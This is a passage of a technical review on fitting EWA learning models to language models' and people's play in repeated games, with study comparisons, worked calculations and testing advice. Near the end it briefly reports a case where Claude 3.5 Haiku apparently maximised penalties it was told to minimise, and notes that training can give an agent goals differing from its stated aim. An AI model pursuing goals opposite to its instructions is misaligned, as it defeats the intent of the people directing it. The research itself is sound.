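All five programs have scores that respond to payoffs and fade over time, as attractions do. The programs for the four language models also update the scores of actions the player didn't choose, as EWA does when δ is above 0, while the program for people updates only the chosen action's score.

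The resemblance to δ is only loose, though. In EWA, δ shrinks the forgone payoff itself, so with δ = 0.5 and κ = 0, an action that would have paid 3 points every round ends up with an attraction of 1.5. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead has a separate learning rate for unchosen actions. If old scores did not fade, that action's score would eventually reach 3, and the learning rate would only determine how quickly.

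Some of the difference in δ between people and language models may come from pooling the people. Wang and colleagues estimated a single set of parameters for all 411 people, which can bias δ downwards in a randomising game like this one. Each language model's record comes from one player, so it is much less exposed to this bias. The difference is therefore not enough to conclude that people ignore forgone payoffs and language models don't.

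Three of the four language models, the two Geminis and GPT-5.1, tracked the opponent in more detail than people did, judging by the programs that fitted them best. They also won more often than people and reached a nearly optimal win rate against the rule-following bots sooner, although people eventually reached similar rates. Wang and colleagues attribute the language models' lead to the more detailed tracking. That is plausible, but it may also have helped that the language models could read the complete history in the prompt, while people had to remember it. People, however, knew that the bots' strategies were fixed, which the language models' prompt did not mention.

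The prompt also labelled each past round a win, tie or loss without giving any points. So a forgone payoff of 3 in the fitted model is the analyst's assumption about what a win was worth to the language model.

The programs for the two Geminis and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable. For each of these models, a program from at least one of the others predicted its games almost as well as the best program did, once the researchers had re-estimated the parameters. The program for people predicted the language models significantly worse than their own programs did, and the language models' programs were also significantly worse at predicting people. Unlike the other three models, GPT OSS 120B, the smaller open model, won less often against the rule-following bots as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not use a long history effectively, a limitation that EWA has no parameter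 to represent.

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, and cite the programs' predictions as support. They also replayed the recorded games, drawing a move from the program in each round, and found win rates close to the real ones. Every round started from the actual history, so this check has the same limits as any forecast made one round ahead.

### Models that reason about the opponent

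Sohail and colleagues included both full and self-tuning EWA among six candidate models of play in rock-paper-scissors. People and language models played against opponents that reasoned to different depths. A level-0 opponent doesn't try to predict the player. A level-1 opponent predicts the player's next move from the player's habits and counters it. A level-2 opponent expects the player to counter the opponent's habits and prepares for that. People faced all three opponents for 40 rounds each, while each run of a language model faced only one, so the researchers combined three runs into one "participant" for fitting. They also renamed the moves J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour some of the usual words.

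Neither form of EWA fitted best in any group. A model called CHASE fitted people and unprompted DeepSeek best. In CHASE, the player keeps revising a belief about how many steps the opponent reasons ahead, and responds accordingly. ToMk, a related model with a simpler way of adjusting the player's confidence in each level of reasoning, fitted GPT-5 best. By the researchers' measure, the best-fitting model in each group had at least a 99% probability of being the most common one there.

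Plain EWA is at a disadvantage against opponents that anticipate a player's choices. If a player has often chosen J, a level-1 opponent will counter it. A player who foresees the counter can prepare for it, but an EWA player starts to move away from J only after the counter has reduced J's payoff. GPT-5 did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people and DeepSeek did worse.

The penalty for extra parameters also affected the ranking. CHASE, with five parameters, had the highest raw likelihood in every group, and for GPT-5 it fitted about as well as ToMk, which has three. The comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-5's choices reflected the opponent's depth of reasoning, but weaker evidence for choosing between the two models' accounts of how they did so.

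When the researchers used "social chain-of-thought" prompting, which asks for a prediction of the opponent's move, the preferred model of DeepSeek's play changed to fictitious play, a special case of EWA. Full EWA evidently did not improve the fit enough to justify its additional parameter. But the prompt may have caused this result, because the researchers had DeepSeek use its prediction to choose the rational reply, and replying to a prediction is most of what a belief learner does. The data add the finding that DeepSeek's predictions resembled a running count of the opponent's past moves.

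The ten-round limit on the history also affects any fitted memory parameter. In an averaging EWA model with φ = 0.9 and a settled experience weight, 35% of the total weight falls on payoffs more than ten rounds old. Sohail and colleagues' language models could not see those rounds, except through traces in later moves. The fitted model therefore has to approximate a sharp cutoff after ten rounds with a gradual decay. This does not explain why EWA lost, because several of its rivals also have fading memories, but it is a reason not to interpret an estimated φ as the language model's rate of forgetting.

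### A winning model that fails in simulation

Sohail and colleagues' inspection game shows how misleading the best-fitting learning model can be, although they did not test EWA. Language models played the employee against a computerised employer. The researchers compared a reinforcement model, fictitious play, "influence play", in which the employee also considers how its own choices change the employer's expectations, and a model with no learning, which gave each player a fixed probability of working.

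They ranked the models by an estimate of how well each would predict choices left out of the fitting. They then simulated whole games from each winner and compared them with the real ones:

| Player | Winning model | Worked, actual | Worked, simulated | Switched, actual | Switched, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement | 1.4% | 66% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
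| DeepSeek, asked to predict | Fictitious play | 40% | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement | 4.8% | 59% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Influence play | 47% | 44% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked to predict | Influence play | 23% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

For Gemini 2.0 Flash without the request to predict, no learning model beat the fixed probability.

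Unprompted DeepSeek worked in about two rounds out of 150, yet the simulated version worked in two thirds of them. The winning model's score implies that it gave DeepSeek's actual choices a typical probability of about 95%, which is easy to achieve for a player that almost always repeats its last action. If DeepSeek had worked at random in 1.4% of rounds, it would have switched actions in about 2.8% of them, seven times as often as it did. Its few rounds of work must therefore have been clustered, in streaks or in a few of the runs. Unlike a fixed probability, the reinforcement model can reproduce streaks, which may be why it won.

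In the simulation, the reinforcement model's probability of working drifted upwards, and the simulated employees earned about 50% more than the real DeepSeek. An agent that learned from its rewards as the model describes would have discovered that working paid better, but DeepSeek kept shirking. The model comparison alone would have suggested that DeepSeek was learning from its payoffs.

The fits for the prompted models and GPT-5 are more trustworthy, because their simulations came close to the actual frequencies of work, although GPT-5 switched actions more often than its fitted EWA model did. An analyst who fits EWA to a language model should also compare simulations with actual play, especially if the language model rarely changes its action.

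### Fifty copies of one player

Sohail and colleagues count 2,099 language-model participants across the two games, but these were repeated runs of four models. Three of the four ran at temperature 0, which makes the output as repeatable as possible. In the inspection game, the estimated variation between runs of the same model was close to zero. The broad statistical assumptions used for people made the estimates for the language models unstable, so the researchers had to adopt tighter ones.

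People with a higher estimated weight on second-order beliefs (beliefs about what the employer expected of them) switched more often and earned more, as the theory predicts. These relationships were weaker and only partly present among copies of one language model, because the copies' parameters barely varied. Sohail and colleagues consider this test of what the parameters mean interpretable only for people.

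Fifty runs help to estimate the average behaviour of one model under one prompt, but they do not show how much the parameters vary between language models. Predicting held-out copies of the same model is also a much easier test than predicting held-out people. To find out what an estimated δ means for a language model, an experimenter could change the payoffs or the information about unchosen actions and check whether the estimate and the behaviour change together.

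### Human-like totals from a different pattern

A language model can match people's average choices while responding quite differently from people to each outcome. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and two language models 100 choices between the same two options. After each choice, they saw the payoff they received and the payoff they would have received from the other option. EWA needs exactly this information, although the task was not a game because it had no co-player.

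In one task, a safe option always gave 0 points. A risky option had a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, and the language models chose it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history. When the researchers reversed the signs, so that the risky option usually lost 1 point but occasionally gained 10, most players avoided it most of the time. Both people and models seemed to give rare events too little weight.

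The language models' reactions from round to round suggest a simpler explanation, that they tend to pick whichever option did better in the last round. After a loss of 10, they mostly avoided the risky option in the next round and then returned to it. A player who always followed this rule would choose the risky option about 90% of the time in this task, without any particular attitude to rare events. People reacted least three rounds after a rare event and most strongly 12 to 15 rounds after it, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to a search for patterns. That delayed reaction would be hard to reproduce with EWA, because the weight it gives an old payoff only fades.

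Horowitz and Plonsky compared the choices with three simple strategies. Each cell shows the share of choices that matched, averaged over four tasks:

| Player | Better option last round | Better average so far | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, history restated in each prompt | 84% | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 91% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini, history restated in each prompt | 82% | 61% | 71% |
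| GPT-4o mini, chat | 78% | 51% | 88% |
| People | 67% | 65% | 50% |

These strategies are close to corners of the EWA cube. Choosing the better option from the last round corresponds to δ = 1 and φ = 0, with a high λ. Win-stay, lose-shift corresponds roughly to δ = 0 and φ = 0, because it repeats a choice that earned a positive payoff and otherwise switches, regardless of the forgone payoff. GPT-4o mini was closer to win-stay, lose-shift in the chat format, but closer to choosing the last round's better option when each prompt restated the history. An estimate of δ for this model could therefore depend heavily on the prompt's layout.

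Gemini 1.5 Flash with the restated history was a partial exception to the short memory. In a task where one option was never worse than the other, it chose that option 96% of the time, slightly more than people did, and in another task it improved slowly over the 100 rounds. Even so, the last round generally had a strong influence on choices, so matching averages are weak evidence of how a player learns. They would not distinguish a fast-forgetting EWA learner from a player with some human-like bias about rare events.

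### A benchmark with nothing to learn from

*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses self-tuning EWA as a benchmark alongside language models in a two-player guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of the average of both numbers wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice.

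The researchers ran self-tuning EWA with parameters from earlier experiments on larger groups, and compared its guesses with those of people and of agents built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People's guesses averaged 29 and varied widely, with 23% at 0. EWA's guesses averaged 11, varied little and were never 0. They would have to move by an average of 22 points to match the human distribution. For the 24 language-model agents, that figure ranged from 14 to 23, and all but one were closer to people than EWA was.

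This is weak evidence against EWA as a learning model, because each game had a single round. Without feedback, EWA's predictions rest on the starting attractions, which the researchers took from a model tuned to games with more players. The researchers also didn't fit EWA to the language models' guesses. The comparison shows that parameters taken from one guessing game can give poor first guesses in another.

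In one set-up, many Haiku agents guessed 33 or 22, the textbook answers for a player who reasons one or two steps ahead from an average of 50. Trencsenyi and colleagues read a sample of the agents' explanations and suspected that the prompt had led the agents to recognise the game-theory material. If so, those agents were applying a solution they already had.

### A ready-made strategy instead of running scores

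A language model might play a repeated game in the same way, by adopting a strategy it could state in words and applying it to the history. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma that fits this account. They called the two actions L and R instead of using the game's usual vocabulary. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and 50 times after each possible outcome of the previous round.

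Several models came close to named strategies. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated unless its partner had just exploited it, which is the strategy called Forgiver. GPT-4o cooperated only after both players had cooperated, which matches grim, a strategy that never cooperates again after a defection. Gemini 2.5 Pro played a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift, and GPT-5 played something between that and Forgiver. Llama 3.3 70B resembled a generous form of tit-for-tat, cooperating in 13 of 50 cases after its partner had exploited it.

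The instructions could override these strategies. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to defecting, with some hesitation from GPT-5 and Llama in the opening round. The payoffs had not changed, and the models had gained no new experience. An analyst could make EWA fit by giving the models new starting attractions, but the learning rule would not explain the switch.

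Pal and colleagues mostly showed the models only one previous round, or two in a further test, so most of their tests could not detect slow learning. They also ran ten-round games with the full history. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout, so these games cannot distinguish a fixed strategy from a learner that started out cooperating. When the models knew which round was the last, only GPT-5 defected in that round. This suggests that GPT-5 planned from the rules, since nothing in the earlier rounds had made defection look better.

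A sharper test would hold the last round constant and vary what came before it. In Pal and colleagues' game, mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an averaging EWA player has δ = 0.3, φ = 0.9, λ = 3, N(0) = 1 and initial attractions of zero. If its partner exploits it in the first round, it cooperates in the second with a probability of 38%. If the same thing happens after a long run of mutual cooperation, the probability is 98%, because one bad round hardly changes the averages. A grim player defects in both cases. An experimenter could show a language model both histories and compare its next moves.

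In Wang and colleagues' data, the stronger models, Gemini and GPT-5.1, improved over many rounds against the same rule-following bot, which rules out the simplest kind of fixed strategy, a reaction to the last round alone. But they could have followed a broader strategy, such as "look for a pattern in the opponent's moves and counter it". A model that did this might play almost at random until it found the pattern and then start winning at once. If it found the pattern at a different round in each game, its average win rate would still rise smoothly, as it does for a gradual learner. Individual games would show the difference, because EWA with moderate parameters predicts a gradual shift rather than a sudden jump when the model finds the pattern.

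In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the language model also worked out each move anew from the written history, so it carried no attractions from one round to the next. EWA could still summarise its choices well. For the prisoner's dilemma, however, current evidence better supports a ready-made strategy. For rock-paper-scissors, the results favour some form of pattern tracking, but they don't show whether the language model updates scores gradually or discovers patterns suddenly.

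### Models from 2024 and 2025

All of these findings belong to particular versions of the models:

| Study | Language models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Plonsky | GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version), Gemini 1.5 Flash-002 | Published March 2025 |
| Trencsenyi and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Published 2025 |
| Sohail and colleagues | DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version), GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | Run August to October 2025 |
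| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT OSS 120B | Run November to December 2025 |
| Pal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B | Published January 2026 |

Sohail and colleagues identify their DeepSeek model only as "deepseek-chat", a name without a date. Their two experiments spanned ten weeks, so we can't tell from the name alone whether the same version played in both.

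Newer models may adapt quite differently. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Fan and colleagues, who used a similar game of ten rounds. In that study, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modelling but still did worse than people. By late 2025, GPT-5.1 and both Gemini 2.5 models had higher win rates than people. To predict a newer model's play with EWA, an analyst would need to re-estimate the parameters from that model's own games and check again whether EWA is the right kind of model for it.

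## Where the assumption of stable payoffs fails

EWA depends on known payoffs, and its attractions are useful only if past payoffs help predict future ones. These assumptions can fail in four ways, which are easy to confuse because each can leave an agent repeating an action that looks like a mistake.

| What goes wrong | Example from the inspection game |
|---|---|
| The payoff table changes | Unobserved shirking now pays 1 point instead of 4 |
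| The co-player changes | An employer who never inspected begins to inspect every round |
| The agent cannot see forgone payoffs | An employee who works never finds out whether an inspector came |
| The analyst has the wrong payoffs | The employee cares about the employer's points too, but the analyst counts only the employee's own |

Ho and colleagues found that self-tuning EWA predicts play in new games as well as full EWA does. However, it has a built-in response only to a change in the co-player, not to a change in payoffs.

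### A detector that watches the co-player

Self-tuning EWA lowers φ, so that the player forgets more, when a co-player does something unexpected. Camerer and colleagues measure surprise by comparing the co-player's latest move with its whole record. Let h_k be the share of rounds so far, including the latest, in which the co-player chose action k. Let r_k be 1 for the action it has just chosen and 0 for every other action. Then

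S(t) = Σ_k [h_k(t) − r_k(t)]²

φ(t) = 1 − S(t)/2

If the co-player repeats the only move it has ever made, S is 0 and φ is 1, so the player forgets nothing. If the co-player instead chooses left nine times and then right, left and right have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so S = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 and φ = 0.19. The player then drops about four fifths of each old attraction. The same switch is less surprising after a shorter streak, so φ is higher, at 0.36 after four identical moves and 0.75 after one.

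When a game's only equilibrium requires players to randomize, a player should expect the opponent's choices to vary, so the detector compares the full history of those choices with the last few rounds. In the inspection game, it uses the last two rounds. If the employer skips inspection nine times and then inspects, φ falls only to 0.84. A second inspection in a row lowers it to 0.33.

Surprise also lowers δ, which self-tuning EWA sets equal to φ in games with a stable pair of actions. Camerer and colleagues compare this drop to freezing in the face of danger, and it can delay the player's response. Suppose the co-player switches to a move against which the player's current action yields 2 and the alternative would have yielded 10. In the round of the switch, δ is 0.19, so the player credits the current action with 2 and the alternative with 1.9. The alternative gets more credit only in the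 next round, when δ has risen to 0.33.

Two recent experiments kept the payoffs fixed and changed the opponent. One of them, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), replaced one prisoner's dilemma strategy with another mid-game. In its results table, the language model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The experiment can't settle which adapts faster, because only ten people took part and the paper's introduction contradicts the table, saying that the language models adapted more slowly than people.

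*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) tested poker agents against opponents that changed style, and measured recovery as the number of hands until an agent was consistently beating a reference strategy again. In a "bait-and-switch", the hardest case for methods that exploit an opponent's history, the paper's own method recovered in 11.9 hands, a search-based rival in 22.5, and a method based on count statistics in 41.7. The count-based method's slow recovery is what one would expect if it kept counting hands from before the switch.

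### A change that the detector misses

The surprise index does not take payoffs as an input. Suppose the co-player makes the same move in every round. Against that move, action A yields 10 for the first 50 rounds and 0 after that, while action B always yields 5. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from an experiment.

With δ = 1 and no forgetting, A has collected 500 points after 50 rounds and B has been credited with 250. B then gains 5 points a round while A gains nothing, so A stays ahead for about 50 more rounds. With φ = 0.9 and averaged payoffs, A's attraction starts at 10 and loses a tenth of its value each round. It is 5.3 after six rounds and falls below B's 5 in the seventh, when it reaches 4.8. Summing the payoffs wouldn't change the timing, because averaging divides both attractions by the same number.

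Self-tuning EWA unexpectedly does worse here than a fixed φ. The co-player has done nothing new, so S stays at 0 and φ at 1, and A keeps its lead for the full 50 rounds. In practice, Camerer and colleagues smooth φ by starting it at 0.5 and gradually blending in the detector's values. This adds some forgetting and, by the same kind of calculation, cuts the delay to about 30 rounds. The delay still grows in proportion to the length of the stable period, so after 500 good rounds it would be nearly 300 rounds, whereas with φ fixed at 0.9 it would still be seven.

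The detector might still react indirectly. If the co-player's payoffs change too, its moves may change, and the player will register surprise at the new moves. This signal is missing against a fixed program, which doesn't respond to changes in its payoffs.

Belief learning and averaging EWA with δ = 1 lead to the same choices only while the payoff table stays fixed. If someone announces new payoffs after round 50, the belief learner applies its old forecast to the new table and switches to B at once. The EWA player applies the new payoffs only to new rounds, so its attractions still contain 50 rounds of the old ones. An experimenter could therefore announce a payoff change to test which procedure better describes a language model.

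### Experiments in which the payoffs change

Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, had language models run a simulated shop. In every round, the model offered each of 24 customers a product and a price, competing with three rule-based sellers. Products combined different levels of three attributes, and the model had to work out which attributes each customer valued. At some point between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers swapped how much they valued two of the attributes, without notice.

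The rival sellers changed only their prices, in small steps throughout the game, and kept their products the same. A detector that tracked their products would therefore have shown no change when the preferences changed.

The researchers compared each model's win rate among the affected customers just before the change with its win rate 30 to 39 rounds after it. The seven models they list differed widely:

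| Model | Average change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −19.2 |

The two models at the bottom had improved fastest before the change, by 40 and 46 points. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that strong early beliefs can be hard to revise. Seven models are too few to establish a general trade-off, but the result shows that fast learning in a stable market does not guarantee fast relearning.

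The paper gives two figures for how quickly the best models recovered, 5 to 10 rounds in one place and 10 to 15 in another. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, took about 30 rounds. The usual form of this algorithm never discounts old results, so slow recovery is expected. The comparison also favours the language models because they received the winning product and price after every auction, while the algorithm received only its own win or loss.

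Judging by their written notes, the models noticed within a few rounds that they were losing customers, but those that never recovered settled on a single new explanation and kept adjusting within it. In self-tuning EWA, φ depends on surprise and sets how much of the past a player keeps, so a player that registers surprise automatically discards much of the past. A language model can notice a change and still hold on to its old conclusions, especially if it has written them down as instructions to itself. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept a list of products and prices under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE."

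*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests agents on text games whose rules they have to discover. The agents sometimes learned more from the raw record of play than from their own summaries, because the record let them re-examine a conclusion that had turned out to be wrong. The benchmark also tests whether agents discard knowledge that still applies. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes but the rules do not, so an ideal learner would keep what it knows about the rules. Agents could still learn more slowly in these games.

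Simpler experiments reverse which of two choices is correct. In one described in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), the correct option always gave a reward and the other never did, until the two swapped. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. An averaging EWA player with δ = 1 and φ = 0.9 would need seven rounds to change its preference. Changing it after one error would require a φ below 0.5.

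A φ that low would hurt the player if the better option paid only 80% of the time, because the player would react to every unlucky result. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices in psychology experiments, on such a task. One option paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Overall, Centaur responded weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the originally better option to the end.

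*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested language models and people on a task in which the correct responses depended on a hidden context. When the context switched, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial. If the structure of the task allowed them to infer the new context, language models were right about 80% of the time on the next trial and people more than 90%. Otherwise, both relearned gradually. EWA with separate attractions for each situation could imitate the gradual relearning. It could not reproduce the sudden recovery if the next trial posed a different problem, because it would have updated only the attractions for the first one.

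These were single-agent tasks, so they show how language models respond to changed rewards but not how they respond when a co-player is also adapting. In markets such as auctions, conditions can also shift between the period used to fit a model and the period used to test it.

### Payoffs the agent cannot see

Suppose A's payoff stays at 10 and B's rises from 5 to 15. If a player with δ = 1 and φ = 0.9 can see forgone payoffs, it again takes seven rounds to change its preference. A player that sees only the payoffs it receives keeps getting 10 and learns nothing about B until it happens to try B. This missing information makes its behaviour look like slow learning, and no change to φ would fix it.

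In *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information* (2008), Ho, Wang and Camerer studied players who knew only the set of possible forgone payoffs. They tested three substitutes for the missing payoff, and each improved EWA's predictions. Suppose an employee works without learning whether an inspector came. Shirking earned 0 the last time the employee tried it, but it would have earned 4 this time.

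| Substitute | Credit to shirking when δ = 1 | Effect, given 2 points for working |
|---|---|---|
| Last payoff received from that action | 0 | Towards working |
| The true forgone payoff, as if the player had guessed it | 4 | Towards shirking |
| Average of the payoffs still possible | 2 | None |

The choice of substitute can therefore reverse the model's prediction. The substitutes also respond differently when payoffs change. A player using the last received payoff would keep crediting B with 5 until it tried B again. A player using the average needs an up-to-date list of what B might pay, which Ahmed and colleagues' shopkeepers did not have. When one lost a customer, it saw the winning offer but did not learn whether another offer of its own would have won.

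An agent with no information about the alternative can get stuck on an option that paid off early. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave people and language models 100 choices between two options that each paid about a quarter of the time. Both groups split their choices roughly evenly on average, but the share going to the first option had a standard deviation across runs of 45 percentage points for DeepSeek at one typical setting, against 18 for people. The figure would have been 50 if half the runs had chosen only the first option and half only the second, so many of DeepSeek's runs must have stayed almost entirely with one option. This didn't reduce the payoff while both options paid equally, but it would give the model few chances to detect an improvement in the other.

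### Payoffs the agent does not pursue

Analysts usually assume that a player is trying to earn the points or money the experimenter offers. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, shows that this assumption can distort the estimates even when the player does want more money. Utility is the value a player places on a payoff. Xie proves that adding a constant to every utility, which standard choice theory treats as irrelevant, leaves learning unchanged only if the player treats chosen and unchosen actions alike, giving forgone payoffs full weight and forgetting at the same rate for both. In EWA, for example, the zero point affects learning when δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, is below 1.

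The constant sets the line between success and failure. Suppose an employee with δ = 0.5 counts anything below 1 point as a failure, and so experiences each payoff as its value minus 1. The employee works for 2 points and sees that shirking would have paid 4. Working is credited with 1 and shirking with half of 3, a gap of 0.5 in favour of shirking. An analyst who uses the written payoffs would need a δ of 0.625 to explain that gap. If the employee instead shirks, earns 0 and sees that working would have paid 2, the analyst would need a δ of 0.75. A single δ fitted to both rounds would fall between these two values, which are both higher than the employee's actual δ of 0.5.

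Xie simulated 1,000 EWA players in a two-action coordination game, with δ set to 0.5 and utility equal to the square root of the money earned. When the fitted model treated money as utility, the average estimate of δ was 0.39. When the model used the correct square-root function but added 2 to every utility, the average was 0.72. These estimates varied by only about 0.01 from one simulated data set to the next, so either model would have given an analyst a precise but wrong result. The estimates of φ stayed close to the true value of 0.9. When Xie estimated the utility of each payoff along with the learning parameters, the average estimate of δ was 0.50.

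Xie then applied a more general model to the twelve games of Chmura and colleagues, using the 463 players who responded to their opponents' past moves. The data were inconsistent with the assumption that players' utility equaled their monetary payoff. Players were risk-averse and treated a payoff of zero as a failure. The general model also predicted held-out types of game better than EWA did.

In that model, forgone payoffs had a weight of about 3, but the history of an unchosen action faded much faster, with 25% surviving each round compared with 92% for a chosen one. A utility of 1 received every round would build up to a score of about 12, while the same utility forgone every round would build up to only about 4. A reader who saw only the weight might conclude that people care more about what they missed than about what they got. An estimate of δ is thus hard to interpret without knowing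 how the model treats forgetting.

For an AI agent, the gap between written and pursued payoffs may be much wider. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an EWA player with δ = 1 learns to defect if it pursues its own points. A player with the same learning rule that pursues the sum of both players' points learns to cooperate, because cooperation yields 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. An analyst who fits EWA to the second player's choices using the written payoffs will probably attribute the misfit to the learning parameters rather than to the wrong goal. The developer's stated aim may not reveal the goal either if training shaped it through an imperfect reward signal.

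An agent may even pursue the opposite of what its instructions ask. In a prisoner's dilemma described in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), players were meant to keep penalties low, but Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size. Reversing the sign of every payoff has the same effect in EWA as reversing the sign of λ. An analyst who allows only positive values of λ would therefore tend to estimate it near zero, and could conclude that the agent ignores payoffs when it responds to them strongly in the wrong direction.

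A simple check is to multiply every payoff by the same positive number. As *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out, this leaves all preferences and equilibria unchanged, so a player that responds only to the structure of the game should play the same way. But an EWA player with a fixed λ chooses the action with the higher attraction more consistently when payoffs are larger.

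The results so far are mixed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10 and found no qualitative effect on language models' decisions. In the 2025 study with the Vietnamese prompt, Mistral Large defected more when the payoffs were larger, as an EWA player with δ = 1 would, but GPT-4o became more selfish when they were smaller. An analyst who fits EWA to GPT-4o at one payoff scale should not expect the estimates to hold at another.

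The payoffs that a model pursues could also change during a game, even if the written payoffs stay fixed. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses language models' moves and step-by-step reasoning to infer the payoffs they pursue. In its equations, these payoffs change with the number of rounds left and with how far opponents depart from a cooperative level of play. The researchers derived the equations from the experiments that the equations describe, so it is not yet clear whether they predict play in new games.

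Xie's method offers another way to recover the payoffs an agent pursues, but it needs a lot of data and enough variety in the payoffs. Xie notes that Salmon's discouraging results came from samples of 40 players. An experimenter can cheaply run a language model 1,000 times and vary the payoff table between runs. But if the model's goal depends on the prompt, the estimated utilities apply only to the prompts used in those runs.

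## Testing a learning model's predictions of AI agents

Camerer and colleagues designed their safeguards for people, who differ from one another and cannot erase their memory of a match and replay it. A developer can run thousands of copies of one AI agent and replace them all overnight, which weakens some of the safeguards but also allows tests that are impossible with people.

### Held-out rounds and held-out copies

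The easiest held-out test is to fit EWA to the first part of a match and predict the rest. But the later rounds have the same co-player, payoffs, prompt and model version as the earlier ones. A rule such as "works every third round" could therefore score perfectly without showing how the employee would respond to a different inspection schedule. With a language model, the history in the prompt does get longer in later rounds, so the test could detect a decline like that of GPT OSS 120B, whose results got worse as the game went on.

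Holding out players was the main safeguard in the seven-game test. Sohail and colleagues found almost no variation between copies of one language model, so holding out players does little when all of them are such copies. If a study has 200 runs, 50 from each of four language models, a random split puts runs of every model on both sides and so doesn't test the predictions on new players. Leaving out one language model at a time does, but it yields only four results.

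Copies of the same match also weaken the penalty for extra parameters. Suppose an extra parameter raises the log likelihood of a 150-round match by 0.5 points because it fits a chance feature of that match. The Bayesian information criterion requires a gain of 2.5 points, so the analyst rejects the parameter. With 50 identical copies of the match, the gain rises to 25 points but the required gain rises only to 4.5, so the analyst accepts the parameter. An analyst can avoid this by counting near-identical matches as one.

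### New games, new co-players and new versions

Held-out games and co-players remain informative because the model must predict something that was not in the data it was fitted to. Wang and colleagues had the same kinds of bot in their training and test data. An analyst could instead fit EWA to an agent's play against 14 of the 15 bots and predict its play against the last. A harder test would be to fit EWA to play against the seven rule-following bots and predict play against the eight that track the player's moves. If φ and δ describe how the agent learns, the same values should predict its play against both groups.

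The analyst has to freeze the parameters before this test. Re-estimating them first, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared players, tests a model's structure but not the old estimates. To measure how much re-estimation helps, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, propose dividing the error of a model estimated elsewhere by the error of the same model re-estimated on the new data. A ratio near 1 means that the old estimates predict about as well as the new ones, although both errors could be large.

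The same ratio can show whether estimates survive a new model version. The co-players' versions matter too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of Anthropic employees. More capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. Upgrading a co-player can therefore change an agent's payoffs, and so what it learns, even if its own model stays the same.

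### Fresh data and simulated matches

Camerer and colleagues had to ask other researchers for fresh data, but an analyst of AI agents can publish a fitted model's predictions and run the new games the same day. The analyst can also search for games that the model is likely to get wrong, which can reveal failures that would not show up in donated data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes how Fudenberg and Liang did this for a simple model of people's first moves. They trained an algorithm to predict the model's accuracy on a given payoff table, generated many new tables, and had people play those with low predicted accuracy. The model had predicted existing experiments very well, but it did poorly on the new games.

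Simulating whole matches is a separate check. It can reveal that the model with the highest likelihood plays quite differently from the agent, as happened with unprompted DeepSeek in the inspection game. Sohail and colleagues accepted a simulated frequency only if, allowing for uncertainty in the fitted parameters, it had more than a 97.5% probability of being within 5 percentage points of the observed frequency.

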